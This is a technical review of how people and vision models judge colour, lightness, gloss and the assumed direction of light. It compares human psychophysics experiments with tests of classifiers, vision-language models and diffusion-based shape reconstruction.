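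Researchers made ten versions of nearly every photograph in the ImageNet validation set, 491,010 images in all. Six CNNs lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. AlexNet, the oldest, lost 11.2 points, and the more accurate ResNet50 was almost as sensitive, losing 11.1.

Afifi and Brown checked this with real camera processing. They collected 518 raw photographs, which store the sensor's data before any white balance, and developed each one with different settings. They then tested two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 73.4%, and a smaller network's from 46.7% to 40.4%. AlexNet had lost 13.6 points on artificial casts of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, so the artificial casts may overstate the damage, though the two sets of pictures also differ in other ways.

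Correcting the white balance before classification raised AlexNet's accuracy on the raw photographs from 73.4% to 77.2%. Adding artificial colour casts to its training pictures raised it to 78.8%, almost the original level. A tester who finds that coloured light changes a model's labels can also test a grey version of each image. If the model labels the grey version correctly but the orange one incorrectly, the misleading colour caused the error.

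### Colour and lightness in VLMs

A classifier can label an object correctly under any light without recognising that its surface stayed the same. Asking a VLM about the surface tests for this recognition, which vision scientists call perceptual constancy. It means judging a property such as colour or gloss as unchanged when the light changes how it looks.

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted classic psychology experiments to test 155 VLMs, mostly with photographs and videos. The paper gives the number of test items as both 236 and 253. Mean accuracy was 58.8% for colour, 58.4% for judging size at different distances and 72.3% for judging shape from different angles. Scores ranged from below 20% for some small models to above 90% for the best, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

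Models with ten times as many parameters, the values that a network adjusts in training, scored about ten points higher on colour on average, but size explained only about 10% of the differences between models. The colour score alone doesn't show that the light caused the errors, because a model may also misinterpret the question or identify the wrong object. Asking the same question about the same scene under white light would separate errors caused by the light from these other errors. The models tested are from the GPT-4o generation, so the scores don't describe current models.

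Lightness is how pale or dark a surface appears, as distinct from how much light reaches the eye. Comparing a surface with its surroundings helps a viewer judge lightness, because dim light darkens both. But the comparison misleads when the surroundings really are darker. Two identical grey squares, one on a dark wall and one on a bright wall, look different to most people.

In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) tested whether VLMs make the same mistake. They avoided famous illusions, whose answers a model may have memorised, and used an image generator to build new ones into realistic scenes. Other pictures tested colour. In one, a coloured filter removed every red pixel from a red uniform, but people still saw the uniform as red. The researchers kept a picture as an illusion if it deceived at least three of the five people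 who judged it.

Most of the VLMs were first trained further on pictures without illusions, so that they could compare colours reliably. They then answered more than 75% of the questions about such pictures correctly, but did much worse on the illusions. Some of their errors matched people's, while others matched neither people's answers nor the pixels. Asking explicitly for the pixel values or for what a person would see made little difference. In the OFA family of models, the larger versions gave more human-like answers.

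The human-like errors suggest that these VLMs also judge a patch relative to its surroundings. These errors are only indirect evidence of lightness constancy, because the pictures varied the background, not the lighting. A direct test would show the models the same grey card under strong and weak light and ask whether the card's paint had changed.

### The same material under different light

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) is closer to such a test. It uses rendered images of objects in ten shapes and 135 materials under six lighting environments. Each environment is a panorama of a real place, such as a machine shop or a small cathedral, that records how much light arrives from every direction. The materials came from 15 base surfaces, each in nine versions that varied in roughness and in how metallic they were.

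In the simplest task, the viewer sees a reference object and two candidates and chooses the candidate made of the same material. Either the light or the shape differs between the reference and the candidates, never both. A second task adds context images, and a third also adds another wrong candidate. The researchers tested 12 open-weight VLMs and recruited 84 people for each task.

Newer models did far better than older ones. With two candidates, where guessing gives 50%, LLaVA-1.6 34B scored 49.9%, Qwen2.5-VL 32B 60.9%, Qwen3-VL 32B 72.2% and Qwen3.8 27B 77.0%. People scored 80.2%. The table compares people with Qwen3.8, the best model, for each type of change.

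| Task | Light changes: people | Light changes: Qwen3.8 | Shape changes: people | Shape changes: Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 77.3% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 74.1% |
| Two candidates, with context | 74.4% | 76.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% |
| Three candidates, with context | 62.1% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 55.8% |

Qwen3.8 handled changes in light about as well as people did, but it was clearly worse when the shape changed. When only the light changes, each spot on the reference corresponds to the same spot on the candidates, so a model could compare them point by point. A new shape bends and moves the surface pattern, which makes this strategy harder. Changing the viewpoint along with the light would test whether Qwen3.8 depends on point-by-point comparison. The light in the six environments differs in direction, colour and strength all at once, so the scores don't show which matters most.

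Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also asked which of two objects looked glossier and which looked more metallic. People showed only limited constancy. When two objects had the same roughness and metallic properties, people reported a difference in gloss 62.8% of the time if only the lighting differed and 36.6% of the time if only the shape differed. Qwen3.8 reported a difference about as often as people when the lighting changed, but only 22% of the time when the shape changed. People and Qwen3.8 judged objects glossier in the same environments, with the machine shop near the top and the small cathedral near the bottom.

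A model that imitates people's judgements of gloss will therefore often be wrong about the physical surface, so the tester has to decide whether to score it against those judgements or against the surface itself. Answers about gloss can also conflict with answers about material. When a pair differed in material and Qwen3.8 reported differences in both gloss and metallic appearance, it still called the material the same in 39.5% of cases, compared with 14% for people. Asking about only one of these properties would have missed the inconsistency.

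## Measuring which way people assume the light falls

Most people interpret ambiguous shading as if the light came from overhead. To test whether a model does the same, a tester needs to know how consistently people make this assumption, how easily other evidence overrides it, and exactly which direction they assume the light comes from.

### Turning a shaded disk

The usual test picture contains grey disks whose brightness changes smoothly from one edge to the other. When some disks are bright at the top and others at the bottom, most people see the top-bright ones as bumps and the bottom-bright ones as dents. Turning the picture upside down swaps the bumps and dents. Turning it by 90 degrees, so that the bright edges are at the sides, weakens the impression of depth.

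To find the assumed direction more exactly, the tester turns the shading in small steps and asks at each step whether the shape looks like a bump or a dent. Stone and colleagues used 36 directions, 10 degrees apart. Each picture held four disks, two shaded one way and two the opposite way, with a cross marking the disk to judge. Eight people aged 21 to 26 each made 1,152 judgements, 32 per direction. They received no feedback, because it could have changed their assumption during the experiment.

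The tester then fits a curve to the answers. Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021), in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, used

P(bump) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = a + b cos θ + c sin θ

Here θ is the angle of the picture, with 0 for upright and negative values for a turn to the left. The assumed direction is arctan(c/b). If the best fit is a = 0.5, b = 3 and c = −1.2, the direction is arctan(−0.4), or about 22 degrees left of overhead. At that angle the person answers "bump" 98% of the time, and at the opposite angle 6% of the time. The number a raises or lowers the curve at every angle, so it accounts for any general tendency to answer "bump".

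Someone who assumed light from below could have b = −3 and c = 1.2, which gives the same arctangent. The tester therefore has to check the signs of b and c as well as their ratio.

These averages leave out some people. Kobayashi and colleagues excluded four of their first 26 participants because the curve fitted their answers poorly, and another saw no bumps at any angle and didn't take part in the main experiment. A comparison that drops such people but keeps every model will make people look more uniform than they are.

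### Finding the odd disk

Kleffner and Ramachandran (1992) used visual search, which doesn't require naming a shape. The viewer looks for one disk shaded differently from the rest, and the tester records how the search time changes with the number of disks. If the search takes 600 milliseconds with 4 disks and 1,000 with 12, each extra disk adds 50 milliseconds. If the time stays near 600, the odd disk stands out at once.

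*Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination* (2013) summarises the usual result. People quickly find a disk that appears lit from below among disks that appear lit from above, but the reverse search takes effort. The common explanation is that light from below is unusual enough to attract attention. Ostrovsky and colleagues disagree, in a study the paper cites.

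A tester can also estimate the assumed light direction by turning the whole display to find the angle at which search is fastest, although search time depends too on how easily the viewer can see the difference in brightness. Kobayashi and colleagues recount that in 2007 Adams gave the same people search, shape and surface-colour tasks, and found that their assumed directions correlated across all three. In 2008 she found that gravity affected the direction in the shape task but not in the search task, so one task can't always replace the other.

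### Above, and usually to the left

All eight people in Stone and colleagues' experiment assumed that light came from the left of overhead. Their peaks ranged from 7 to 34 degrees left, with a mean of 18. The average also varies between experiments. *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* (Adams and Elder, 2014) found an average peak only 3 degrees from overhead, a difference that may not be real.

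Nobody has firmly explained the leftward bias. Sun and Perona found a difference between left- and right-handed people, and suggested that people light their desks from the side opposite the writing hand to keep its shadow off the page. Several later studies did not find this difference. Another study found a strong leftward bias in English readers but little or none in Hebrew readers, who read from right to left. Kobayashi and colleagues found no significant difference in the bias between Japanese speakers, who often read vertical lines ordered from right to left, and speakers of European languages.

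The researchers also tested whether people use the same assumption to judge lightness. In the relief task, participants judged the relief of the middle hexagon in a honeycomb of seven hexagons with shaded edges. In the lightness task, they saw two copies of the same grey panel, one turned upside down, and chose the darker one. Most chose the panel that seemed to face upwards. If people assume that light comes from overhead, they should expect an upward-facing panel to receive more of it. When both panels are equally bright in the picture, they should therefore conclude that the upward-facing one has darker paint.

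| Experiment | People | Judgement | Average assumed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues | 8 | Bump or dent | 18° left |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, Osaka | 20 | Bump or dent | 22° left |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, Milan | 20 | Bump or dent | 15° left |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, Osaka | 20 | Which panel is darker | 1° left |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, Milan | 20 | Which panel is darker | 1° right |

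The difference between the two tasks appeared in both cities. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that people have separate lighting priors for relief and lightness, partly because the light direction a person assumed in one task did not significantly predict the direction they assumed in the other. The correlations were 0.05 in Osaka and 0.33 in Milan. But with 20 people, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.67, so a fairly strong link can't be ruled out.

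The averages are better evidence of two lighting priors than the correlations are, but they aren't proof. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that simpler features of the image may contribute to the lightness effect, so the panels may only partly measure an assumption about light. Adams's surface-colour task, which did correlate with relief, used objects that had visible lighting and could themselves look raised or hollow. A tester should therefore compare a model's bump-or-dent answers with people's answers to the same question, not with a light direction measured from lightness.

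### Which way is up

"Overhead" could mean away from the ground or towards the top of the viewer's head. You can test which one people assume with a disk that is bright on the left. It tends to look like a bump if you tilt your head to the left and a dent if you tilt it to the right, although the disk hasn't moved relative to the ground.

In *Gravity-dependent change in the ‘light-from-above’ prior*, Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018) strapped seven men into a seat on a robot arm and tested them in 12 positions, 30 degrees apart, around a full circle from upright. They also tested the men lying on their backs, where gravity doesn't favour any direction in the picture. When the men lay on their backs, the average peak for the assumed light direction was 32 degrees left of the top of the head. It stayed between 20 and 32 degrees left across the tilted positions, so the assumed light turned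 almost completely with the viewer.

The remaining changes were small but systematic. Part of the reason is that the eyes roll slightly in the opposite direction when the head tilts, by up to about 5.4 degrees. That alone did not fit the results well, so the researchers added a term for the organs in the inner ear that sense tilt:

change in peak = −0.52 × 14.7° × sin φ cos φ − 0.48 × 5.4° × sin φ

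Here φ is the tilt of the head. For a tilt of 45 degrees, the first term is −3.8 degrees and the second is −1.8, so the peak moves almost 6 degrees back towards the true vertical. For a tilt of 90 degrees, it moves less than 3 degrees.

The formula accounted for 94% of the variation in the average change, but the sample was only seven men, and the researchers chose two of the formula's numbers to fit the data. They also point out that sin φ cos φ equals half of sin 2φ. Any process that produces a wave of that frequency would fit equally well, so the formula doesn't establish that the brain multiplies two signals from the inner ear.

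The practical conclusion is more certain. People tested for comparison with a model should sit upright and keep their heads still, so that the top of the picture is up relative to their eyes, their heads and gravity.

### Why consistent answers don't show a strong prior

A person who calls a top-bright disk a bump on 95% of trials seems to have a strong expectation of overhead light. Stone and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. In their model, a person compares the evidence for a bump with the evidence for a dent, and random noise disturbs the comparison. The evidence is measured in decibels, as 10 × log₁₀ of the odds, and the chance of answering "bump" depends on

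evidence / (√2 × noise)

If overhead light is three times as likely as light from below, and bumps and dents are equally common, the evidence is 4.8 decibels. With 2 decibels of noise, the value Stone and colleagues assumed, the person answers "bump" 95% of the time. With 1 decibel of noise, evidence of 2.4 decibels, or odds of 1.7 to 1, produces the same 95%. More trials can't separate the two explanations, because the answers depend only on the ratio of evidence to noise. The peak of the curve doesn't have this problem, because changing the noise stretches or flattens the estimated prior without moving its peak.

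To measure how strong the prior is, the tester has to set it against other evidence. Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011), in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak*, placed ambiguous disks in scenes that had visible cues to the light's direction. People's answers fitted a compromise between the prior and the cues, with surprisingly little weight on the prior. Lighting cues that people could barely perceive were enough to override it.

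A compromise of this kind is easy to calculate with arrows. Suppose the prior makes a light direction θ likely in proportion to e^(p cos(θ − θ_p)), where θ_p is its favourite direction and p its strength, and the cue does the same with θ_c and c. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the sum of the two cosines is itself a cosine whose peak lies along

p × (arrow towards θ_p) + c × (arrow towards θ_c)

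If the prior for overhead light has strength 1 and a cue for light from the right has strength 3, the combined arrow goes 1 up and 3 to the right, so the most likely direction is about 72 degrees to the right of overhead. Equal strengths would give 45 degrees.

A disk that is bright at the top provides a harder test, because it fits only light from directly above or directly below. If bumps and dents are equally common, the odds of a bump are e^(2u), where u is the upward part of the combined arrow:

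| Evidence about the light | Upward part u | Likelier answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only, strength 1 | 1 | Bump | 7.4 to 1 |
| Prior and a cue from the right, strength 3 | 1 | Bump | 7.4 to 1 |
| Prior and a cue from below, strength 1.2 | −0.2 | Dent | 1.5 to 1 |
| Prior and a cue from below, strength 3 | −2 | Dent | 55 to 1 |

The strengths are invented, but they show that a weak prior can determine nearly all of someone's answers when no cue opposes it, yet be overridden by a slightly stronger cue. They also show that a tester needs cues that oppose the prior, since the cue from the right is three times as strong as the prior but doesn't change the answer for this disk.

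Conflicting cues do not always clearly reverse the perceived shape. *Visual perception and natural illumination* (Murray and Adams, 2019) shows shaded objects whose cast shadows indicate light from below. The shadows make the objects' shape more ambiguous, and one object that would otherwise look hollow might look raised.

### A lamp outside the picture

The lighting in the room can also provide a cue. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, printed shaded disks on ordinary paper and varied the position of the only lamp between participants. Proulx then checked whether each bump-or-dent answer was consistent with light from above.

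| Lamp | People | Answers that fitted light from above |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 5 | 100% |
| Below the picture | 14 | 48% |
| Below the picture, with a board blocking its beam | 9 | 35% |

The board kept the lamp from shining directly on the paper, so the effect probably wasn't due to light catching the paper's grain. Knowing where the lamp was seems to have been enough to produce it. The 48% doesn't describe a typical person, because six of the 14 mostly followed the lamp and the others mostly did not. With groups this small, another sample could easily give a different average. The overhead condition can't measure the prior alone, because the lamp was where the prior already places the light.

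An older experiment by Berbaum, Bever and Chung also suggests that people use what they know about the room. They lit a real muffin pan from below and used mirrors to make the light seem to come from above. People saw the hollows and bumps that fitted the light direction they remembered, even when shadows from sticks on the pan showed the true direction.

Testers usually avoid the problem by using a dark or dim room where the screen is the main source of light. Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, tested people in the dark. Researchers who collect human answers online can't control where participants' lamps are, so they should at least ask participants about them.

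### The expectation of bumps

People tend to assume that light comes from overhead and that objects bulge outwards, and both assumptions affect these answers. Liu and Todd (2004) objected that textbooks often present the overhead-light explanation as if it were established fact.

The number of disks in the picture determines how much this matters. Adams and Elder report that a single shaded disk looks like a bump whichever side is bright. When they added a second disk with the opposite shading, people usually saw one bump and one dent. Two bumps would have needed two lights from opposite directions, and people tend to assume that one light falls on the whole scene. Murray and Adams describe how an array of disks can switch between bumps and dents, but all of them fit the same light at any one time.

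Stone and colleagues found that their participants had almost no preference for bumps over dents, but the display had cancelled the preference. Every picture contained two disks of each kind, so anyone who assumed a single light had to see equal numbers of bumps and dents. Testers should use pairs or groups with opposite shading to measure the expected direction of light, and single disks to measure the expectation of bumps.

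Cast shadows can produce the same conflict. In one experiment in *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows* (2017), people viewed disks with a cast shadow in various positions. Wherever the shadow fell, they mostly saw plain grey disks as flat and shaded disks as convex. The preference for convex shapes "totally overturned" the assumption that light comes from above, and people instead took it to come from the disk's bright side.

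### Highlights

A glossy surface reflects a small bright spot called a highlight, which people take as a sign of a bump. Adams and Elder showed ten people pairs of disks with opposite shading and asked them to judge one disk in each pair. They saw that disk as a bump in 64% of trials when only it had a highlight, 60% when both disks had one, 50% when neither did, and 46% when only the other disk did.

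The 60% average also means that people sometimes saw both disks as bumps. If they had seen one bump and one dent in every pair, the average would have been 50%. On some trials, the highlights evidently made people give up the assumption of a single light.

Adams and Elder attribute the effect to the rim of a hollow, which can block steeply slanting light before it reaches the place where the highlight should appear. Nothing on a bump blocks the light in this way. In the hollows they simulated, the depth was 0.5 of the half-width and the light was 68 degrees away from the line of sight, so a highlight was just possible. The rim would have blocked it if the depth had been above 0.6 of the half-width and the light more than 79 degrees away. Because of the bas-relief ambiguity, a viewer can't be sure of the depth or the slant, so a visible highlight makes a bump more likely.

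Their later experiments support this. Highlights raised the share of "bump" answers more when the objects were deeper and when the light came from further to the side. These two changes move the highlight in opposite directions across the object, so people can't have relied on its position alone. A highlight also had less effect when it was misaligned with the shading and looked more like a patch of light on a matte surface.

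Highlights had the largest effect when the light came from the side and almost none when the disk was bright at the top, because people already saw that disk as a bump. Testers should therefore use matte disks to measure the light-from-above prior, and sideways shading to measure the effect of highlights.

### The hollow face

In the hollow-face illusion, most people who look at the inside of a mask from a few steps away see an ordinary face that sticks out. If the mask is lit from above, assuming overhead light would lead people to see it correctly as hollow, but they see a normal face lit from below.

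The illusion shows that an expectation about shape can override the expectation of overhead light. It is weaker evidence for a general preference for bumps, because people also know that noses point outwards. Tests with masks of unfamiliar objects would separate what people expect of faces from what they expect of all surfaces.

Ramachandran used such a mask in 1988 to test whether the light that people see on one object affects how they see another. He placed shaded disks in the same display, and people saw them as lit from above, even though the face seemed to be lit from below. This could mean that the face's apparent light had no effect on the disks. But Proulx points out that the real lamp was above the mask, so people who followed the real light would have given the same answers. Repeating the test with the lamp below the mask would make the hollow look like a face lit from above. The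 real and apparent directions would still disagree, but the prior would now match the apparent one.

People who work with unusual pictures may make different assumptions about where light comes from. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* (2024) compared novices with experts in aerial photographs lit from below the line of sight. The novices assumed light from above more strongly than the experts, some of whom were biased towards light from below. The groups were small and the difference was only just significant, but researchers comparing human answers with a model's should record what pictures their participants work with.

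## Measuring which way a model assumes the light falls

A person can say whether a shaded disk looks like a bump or a dent, but most image models have no output for this judgement. A classifier trained on ImageNet has labels for dogs and kettles but none for "raised" or "hollow", so a tester has to infer which light direction it assumes from some other behaviour.

A tester can build a classifier into a program that searches for one disk among many, and record which disks the program finds quickly. If the model reconstructs surfaces, the tester can sample many reconstructions of the same ambiguous picture and count the bumps and dents. The tester can also ask a VLM questions, but its answers will depend partly on how it handles questions in general.

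### Searching with a classifier's features

Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Search Asymmetry*, built a program called eccNET that looks for a target picture within a larger display. It uses the features of VGG16, trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not train it on shaded disks or on records of human search. A search has three steps:

1. VGG16 processes the target picture and the display.
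2. eccNET slides the target's features over those of the display, at three depths of the network, and combines the results into one map. The map is highest where the display most resembles the target.
3. eccNET moves its gaze to the highest point. If the target is there, the search ends. If not, eccNET computes a new map and moves to the highest point that it hasn't yet visited.

eccNET has sharp vision at the point of gaze and coarser vision further away, at rates based on the visual cortex of macaques. To compare it with people, the researchers convert each search into a time of 376 milliseconds plus 252 for every fixation, or stop of the gaze. They took these numbers from 22 people who looked for a letter T among Ls.

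The lighting test copies Kleffner and Ramachandran's visual-search experiment on people. Each display holds 1, 6 or 12 disks. In one condition, the shading runs sideways, and the target is the one disk with its bright and dark sides swapped. In the other, the shading runs vertically, and the target is bright at the top while the other disks are bright at the bottom. People find the target more easily when the shading is vertical.

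Gupta and colleagues summarise the difference as

asymmetry index = (H − E) / (H + E)

where H is the time that each extra disk adds in the condition that people find harder, and E is the same for the easier condition. Suppose each extra disk adds 40 milliseconds with sideways shading and 10 with vertical shading. The index is (40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6. A model with the opposite pattern gets −0.6, and a model with no difference gets 0.

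A model that takes half a second longer than people on every display can still match their index, because the index uses only the added time per disk. Converting fixations to milliseconds doesn't change a model's index either, because the factor of 252 cancels out. But values of 4 and 1 milliseconds per disk also give an index of 0.6, although few people would notice that difference, and values of 3 and −1 give an index of 2. A tester should therefore report H and E as well.

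eccNET was also faster with vertical shading. It showed the same direction of asymmetry as people in five of six experiments, the others using curves, crosses, letters and tilted lines. Programs that looked at random places, compared raw pixels or went to the most conspicuous spot did not reproduce the human pattern across the six.

To find out where the asymmetry came from, the researchers retrained VGG16 from scratch on ImageNet photographs turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The asymmetry reversed. eccNET now found the target faster when the shading ran sideways, and the gap between the two conditions stayed about the same size. The retrained network classified 66.7% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, against about 72% for the original, so it had still learned useful features.

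The asymmetry disappeared in a network trained on handwritten digits, which have no shading. This is weaker evidence, because search also became much slower. A network that has seen only digits may lack the features to find any shaded disk efficiently.

### Vertical shading or overhead light

Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to the light in the training photographs, which mostly comes from above. Their experiment shows that the training photographs affect which shading is easier for the network, but not that the network interprets shading as if the light came from above rather than below. The experiment compares vertical with sideways shading and doesn't include a search for a bottom-lit disk among top-lit ones, so a network that interpreted shading as if the light came from below could produce the same index.

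A classifier might produce this result without any assumption about light. Photographs look much the same when flipped left to right, but not when turned upside down, since the sky is at the top and animals stand on their legs. Distinguishing top-bright patterns from bottom-bright ones is therefore more useful for classification than distinguishing left-bright from right-bright ones.

The training procedure may have strengthened this difference. Gupta and colleagues flipped photographs left to right before turning them, so the flip exchanged top and bottom in the turned photographs. If they flipped at random, as is usual, the retrained network learned to treat top and bottom as interchangeable, which alone could reverse the search result.

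Swapping the target and the other disks would be a better test. Like people, a network that expects overhead light should find a bottom-lit disk among top-lit disks more easily than the reverse. If it is trained on photographs turned anticlockwise, so that the ground is on the right, its easiest target should be a disk lit from the right. The tester could also train a network on upside-down photographs, which would keep the shading vertical but put the usual light below. Neither test would separate the effect of light on objects from the effect of other things that turn with the photograph, such as a bright sky.

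### The odd disk in VLMs

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, tested VLMs on both versions of the search. Each picture contained up to 18 grey disks shaded like balls, with the target lit from the opposite side to the others. The VLM had to name the quadrant that contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. VLMs have no equivalent of human search time, so the researchers compared accuracy instead. They gave 30 people only 1.5 seconds to view each picture, which made the task hard enough for people to make errors.

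This table averages the accuracies that Burden and colleagues give for the four quadrants:

| Model | Target lit from below | From above | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 55% | 38% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 33% | 30% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 50% | 51% | 44% | 38% |

All three VLMs did better with vertical than with sideways shading, as eccNET did. GPT-4o and Claude, like the people in the study, were also better at finding a target lit from below than one lit from above, which is what we would expect if they assume light comes from overhead. Llama showed no such difference.

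The VLMs often defaulted to one quadrant. GPT-4o chose the bottom right in 55% of trials with left-lit targets, and Claude chose the bottom left in more than 60% of trials in every condition. This bias pulls accuracy towards 25%. It can't explain GPT-4o's advantage with bottom-lit targets, because targets appeared about equally often in each quadrant.

Bottom-lit targets did not "pop out", which would require high accuracy however many disks there are. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose slightly with the number of disks (a correlation of 0.20), perhaps because more disks make it clearer which shading is more common. Its accuracy on top-lit targets fell slightly (−0.12).

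Burden and colleagues conclude that these VLMs learned the usual direction of light from their training images. But brightness alone could produce the same advantage. If patterns that are bright at the bottom are rare in photographs, a VLM may respond strongly to them without treating the disks as solid objects. A tester could check this with disks split sharply into a light half and a dark half, which keep the vertical contrast but look flat. If the advantage remained, it would not depend on the disks appearing three-dimensional. The models date from 2024, so the scores don't describe current VLMs.

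### Counting bumps and dents

Search tests show which disks a model can tell apart, but they don't show what shape the model assigns to them. The diffusion model of Han and colleagues outputs a shape, so a tester can run it many times and count how often the reconstruction is closer to each of the two shapes that fit the picture.

Turning the picture upside down separates assumptions about light from assumptions about relief, as it does with people, and counts from both positions also show how strong each assumption is. Let r be the model's odds for bumps over dents, and s its odds for light from above over light from below. If a bump requires light from above in the upright picture, then

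odds of a bump, upright = r × s

odds of a bump, upside down = r / s

Multiplying the two odds gives r², and dividing the first by the second gives s². Suppose 90 of 100 reconstructions are bumps when the picture is upright (odds of 9 to 1) and 50 of 100 are bumps when it is upside down (1 to 1). Both r² and s² are then 9, so the model favours both bumps and overhead light by 3 to 1. A tester who used only the upright picture might have concluded that the model favoured overhead light by 9 to 1. The calculation assumes that the model produces each shape in proportion to the probability it assigns to that shape, which imperfect training or sampling can prevent.

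Han and colleagues tested whether the light in the training images affects the model's answers. Their training set contained about 8,000 rendered images of 400 objects, cut into 16 × 16 pixel squares. Normally they pair the shading in each square inside an object with both the original relief and its reversal. The reversed relief gives the same shading when lit from the opposite side, so these pairs teach the model that both directions are equally likely.

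For this experiment, the researchers left out the reversed copies and trained two models on the same shapes. The first model's training images were lit from above and from below equally often, while 80% of the second model's were lit from above. The researchers then gave both models an ambiguous picture that people usually see as hollow, and drew 50 reconstructions from each. The first model produced a fairly even mix of hollow and raised shapes. The second produced hollow shapes more often, as expected if it had learned that light usually comes from above.

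This is better evidence about light than the rotated photographs. Only the light differed between the two training sets, so a bright sky or the posture of animals can't explain the shift. But the researchers used only one test picture and plotted the results without giving percentages. A model that had learned the 80% exactly, and had no bias toward raised or hollow shapes, would produce hollow shapes in about 80% of reconstructions. With 50 reconstructions, the 95% margin of error around that figure is about ±11 percentage points, so even a published percentage would give only a rough estimate of how closely the model matched its training set.

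Leaving out the reversed copies can also bias how a model interprets relief. Using a picture of four shaded circles, Han and colleagues measured how far a model's reconstructions were from an even split between the two possible shapes. The distance was 12.6 with the copies and 33.8 without them. They suggest that the model had learned to expect round things to bulge because most round objects in the training set do.

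When a picture contains four disks, people's assumption of a single light leaves only two of the 16 possible combinations of bumps and dents. Han and colleagues' model gives the same two answers only with an added step that makes its squares agree on the light direction. The step estimates the direction that best fits each square's shading, then reverses the relief of squares in the minority. It favours no particular direction. Without this step, each disk can reverse independently, so testers comparing such a model with people should report whether they used it.

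The researchers also tested other groups' pretrained models. Wonder3D and Marigold, both derived from the image generator Stable Diffusion, tended to produce shapes consistent with light from above. Given a picture of rounded bumps lit from below, both reconstructed hollows. Depth Anything, which always gives the same output for a given picture, reconstructed bumps. It may be biased toward bulging surfaces, and turning the picture upside down would help test this.

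All three models also interpreted each of two satellite pictures of Martian craters in only one way. People often mistake the craters in such pictures for hills. Han and colleagues drew 25 reconstructions per picture from Wonder3D and Marigold, so a single unlucky run does not explain the lack of variety. Their own model produced both craters and hills.

### Asking about shadows

A VLM can answer questions about light directly. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) asked 21 VLMs about cast shadows in ShadowBench, a benchmark with 458 real scenes. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 open-weight models with 2 to 78 billion parameters.

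The researchers had two photographs of each scene, one with an object and one without it. Comparing the two gives the strength of the shadow at each point. If a patch of pavement has a brightness of 200 without the object and 120 in its shadow, the shadow removes 1 − 120/200, or 40%, of the brightness. This let them make one version with the correct shadow and one with no shadow. In a third version, they mirrored the object and its shadow but left the background unchanged, so the shadow no longer matched the light in the scene.

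Morita and colleagues tested the VLMs on three tasks: identifying the direction of a visible shadow, inferring the direction of a missing one from the rest of the scene, and judging whether a shadow was consistent with the light. The last task used either one picture with a yes-or-no question or the correct and mirrored versions side by side. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the left picture would score 50%.

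The score was balanced accuracy, which is calculated by finding the accuracy separately for each correct answer and then averaging the results. If the choices are left, down and right, a model that always answers "right" gets all the right-hand shadows correct and all the others wrong, so it scores (0 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 33.3%.

| | Read, 2 choices | Read, 3 choices | Infer, 3 choices | Judge one picture | Pick from two |
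|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| People | 97.6% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 88.6% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 81.7% | 46.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0% | 86.8% | 42.0% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.9% | 85.8% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% |

Gemini did best at reading, inferring and picking from two. Without the shadow, its score fell from 88.6% to 50.8%, which is the fair comparison because both scores come from three choices. The human scores come from three master's students, who answered questions on 80 scenes per task. Their score of 85.7% has a margin of error of about ±8 points, far less than the 35-point gap between people and Gemini. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Gemini in June 2026, and neither is now its company's newest model.

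Neither asking the VLMs to reason step by step nor telling them to consider neighbouring shadows, the sky and the lighting helped them infer missing shadows. Each instruction raised the open models' accuracy by an average of 0.4 points.

When the shadow was missing, most VLMs favoured one direction. Fourteen of the 19 open models gave the same direction for at least 80% of the scenes, and 17 of the 19 chose "right" more often than any other answer. A shadow on the right implies light from the left, the side that people also tend to favour. But the models may just prefer the word "right". Changing the order of the choices left average accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the word's position in the list is not the cause. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester could ask which side the light comes from. A model that assumes light from the left should answer "left", while one that prefers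 the word "right" should still answer "right".

The yes-or-no question was also unreliable because models tended to repeat one answer. Most models called nearly every shadow consistent, while Gemini and some of the Gemma models usually called shadows inconsistent. A tester who asks a VLM whether a shaded disk is a bump risks the same problem. A safer test would be to show two disks with opposite shading, ask which one is the bump, then swap their positions and ask again. A model that relies on the shading will pick the same disk both times.

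Even the paired task can hide some ability. Morita and colleagues report how often each model was right in both orders. Together with its overall accuracy, this gives the share of pairs in which it was wrong in both:

| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Answer changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 19.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 17.2% | 9.0% | 73.8% |
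| Gemma 4 12B | 29.2% | 17.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.2% | 1.6% | 96.2% |

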